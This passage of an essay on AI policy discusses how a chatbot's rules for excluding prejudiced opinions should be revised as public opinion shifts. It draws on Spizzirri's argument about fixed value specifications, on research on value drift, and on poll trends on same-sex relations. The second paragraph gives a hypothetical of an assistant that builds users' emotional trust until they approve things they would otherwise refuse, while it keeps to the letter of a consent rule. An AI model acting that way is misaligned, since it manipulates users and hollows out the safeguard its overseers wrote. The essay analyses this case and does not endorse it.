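Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no fixed statement of values is enough to keep a capable AI system aligned with people. He combines three philosophical problems. Facts about what people prefer don't establish what they ought to prefer. Values such as liberty and equality conflict, and there is no common scale for weighing them. And an AI system changes the world it works in, so the concepts in its rules stop fitting it.

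His example of the last problem is consent. A rule may tell an assistant to get a user's approval before acting. If the assistant later learns to build emotional trust, users may approve things they would otherwise refuse. The assistant still follows the rule as written, but the word "consent" no longer covers everything the rule's writers cared about.

The first two problems clearly apply to exclusion. A poll can't show that an opinion deserves removal, and free expression conflicts with protection from contempt over "never justifiable". But neither problem depends on the rule's age. The back-test relies only on the simpler point that a rule stops fitting once people stop revising it.

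Regular retraining doesn't satisfy Spizzirri, because each update creates a new fixed target. He wants a system whose concepts, not just its data, keep developing through contact with people. He admits nobody knows whether this is achievable. He also accepts that fixed rules are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor from outside, and a chatbot's filter for survey answers is close to such a tool.

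People can revise concepts too, without a machine that develops its own values, as Canada's parliament did when it extended its hatred law to sexual orientation. Spizzirri's argument is therefore a good reason to keep a rule open to revision, but it only weakly supports letting the model revise it.

### Ways to revise a rule

The simplest remedy is to publish each version of the rules with its date and the reason for every exclusion. Meta already lists dated versions of its policy. The reasons matter because an exclusion based on most people's objections loses its basis when opinion changes, while one based on a claim being false loses it only when the evidence or expert judgement changes. Expert judgement does sometimes change. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so anyone who applied an accuracy rule in 1958 might have kept a claim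 that medicine now rejects.

A scheduled review makes someone check those reasons. If the developer tolerates an error of five points and opinion moves by 1.9 points a year, the drift formula gives a review interval of roughly two and a half years. Survey waves five or more years apart are too infrequent for this, so she would need national polls. A review that relied on polls alone could still confirm an old mistake. For example, someone who checked the 1973 rule on same-sex relations in 1987 would have found that disapproval had risen.

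An exclusion with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. This prevents outdated exclusions from lingering, but a protection that people still need can also lapse if nobody remembers to renew it. Expiry dates suit exclusions based on current opinion better than exclusions of incitement to violence.

Continuous updating keeps the delay short but may not change the model as intended. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' stances on topics such as immigration changed during training. Fine-tuning on example answers set those stances early. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers usually changed them little, partly because both answers in a pair tended to express similar values, though one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. A rule is easier to revise in a separate filter than through further training, after which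 the developer has to test whether the model's answers changed.

Extrapolation avoids the delay if the trend continues. The Advocate's *New poll shows support for LGBTQ rights continues to drop* reports that American support for same-sex marriage was 27 per cent in 1996 and 71 per cent in 2022. A straight line through those figures predicts 78 per cent for 2026, but the actual figure is 65 per cent. A developer who had kept the 2022 figure would have been off by six points instead of 13.

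More sophisticated forecasts failed over the same period. Charlesworth and Banaji (2022), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, used millions of tests from an American research website to check forecasts of bias based on data from 2007 to 2016. Attitudes from 2017 to 2020 mostly matched the forecasts, and the researchers' models implied that bias would keep falling. Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, examined 2.5 million new respondents from 2021 to 2024 and found that bias had instead risen on all seven topics they studied.

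For most rules, the best approach is for a developer to record her reasons with a date and schedule a review. She can then correct both exclusions and permissions that have become outdated, and outsiders have a record they can criticise. She can use forecasts and frequent polls to decide when to bring a review forward, but they shouldn't change the rule automatically.

### When opinion turns against a minority

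A rule that follows public opinion closely can remove a protection when people need it most. Suppose a rule excludes answers that fewer than 15 per cent of the population give, and 10 per cent of adults in country B say homosexuality is "never justifiable". If that share rises by 1.5 points a year, it passes 15 per cent in a little over three years. The rule then stops excluding the answer, and it starts to appear in the model's responses to gay users just as they meet more hostility elsewhere.

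Recent American data show that this risk is not just theoretical. Charlesworth and colleagues found that stated bias concerning sexuality, transgender identity, race and skin tone rose by between 10 and 108 per cent. Percentages exaggerate changes from a low base, and stated racial bias had been close to zero in 2020. The respondents were also volunteers, although the researchers weighted the sample to keep its make-up constant. But Gallup's polls on same-sex relations moved in the same direction. Bias also rose more among younger respondents, whose bias had previously fallen most, so a developer can't count on the next generation to reverse the change.

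The causes are in dispute, so nobody can say how long the change will last. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that social upheaval and hostile rhetoric from political leaders made prejudice seem normal. The Survey Center on American Life (2026) points out that acceptance of same-sex relations kept rising during Donald Trump's first term, and mentions a competing explanation, that the public noticed gay people's growing influence.

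One response is a ratchet, a rule that people can tighten but not loosen. Kazeev and Phan propose something like this for honesty and lawfulness, which they want enforced more strictly as institutions allow. A ratchet for prejudice is dangerous if it starts at the wrong time. A developer who based one on the majority's view in 1958 would have permanently excluded approval of interracial marriage.

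Under a safer version, growing acceptance could be enough to readmit a view that attacks nobody, such as approval of a marriage. To withdraw a protection from a group, the developer would need a reason other than the group's falling popularity, and would have to hear from its members first. Someone would still have to judge which views attack people, and a reviewer in 1958 might have judged badly. But to exclude approval of such a marriage, she would have had to explain whom it harmed, which is harder than citing a poll.

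A waiting period helps somewhat against brief swings in opinion. If opinion moves 1.9 points a year and a developer acts only on changes that have lasted three years, her rule will lag about six points behind. That lag is modest, but Americans' moral acceptance of same-sex relations has now been below its peak for more than three years, so the waiting period would already have run out. She would then have to defend the rule's protection of gay people on grounds that don't depend on polls.
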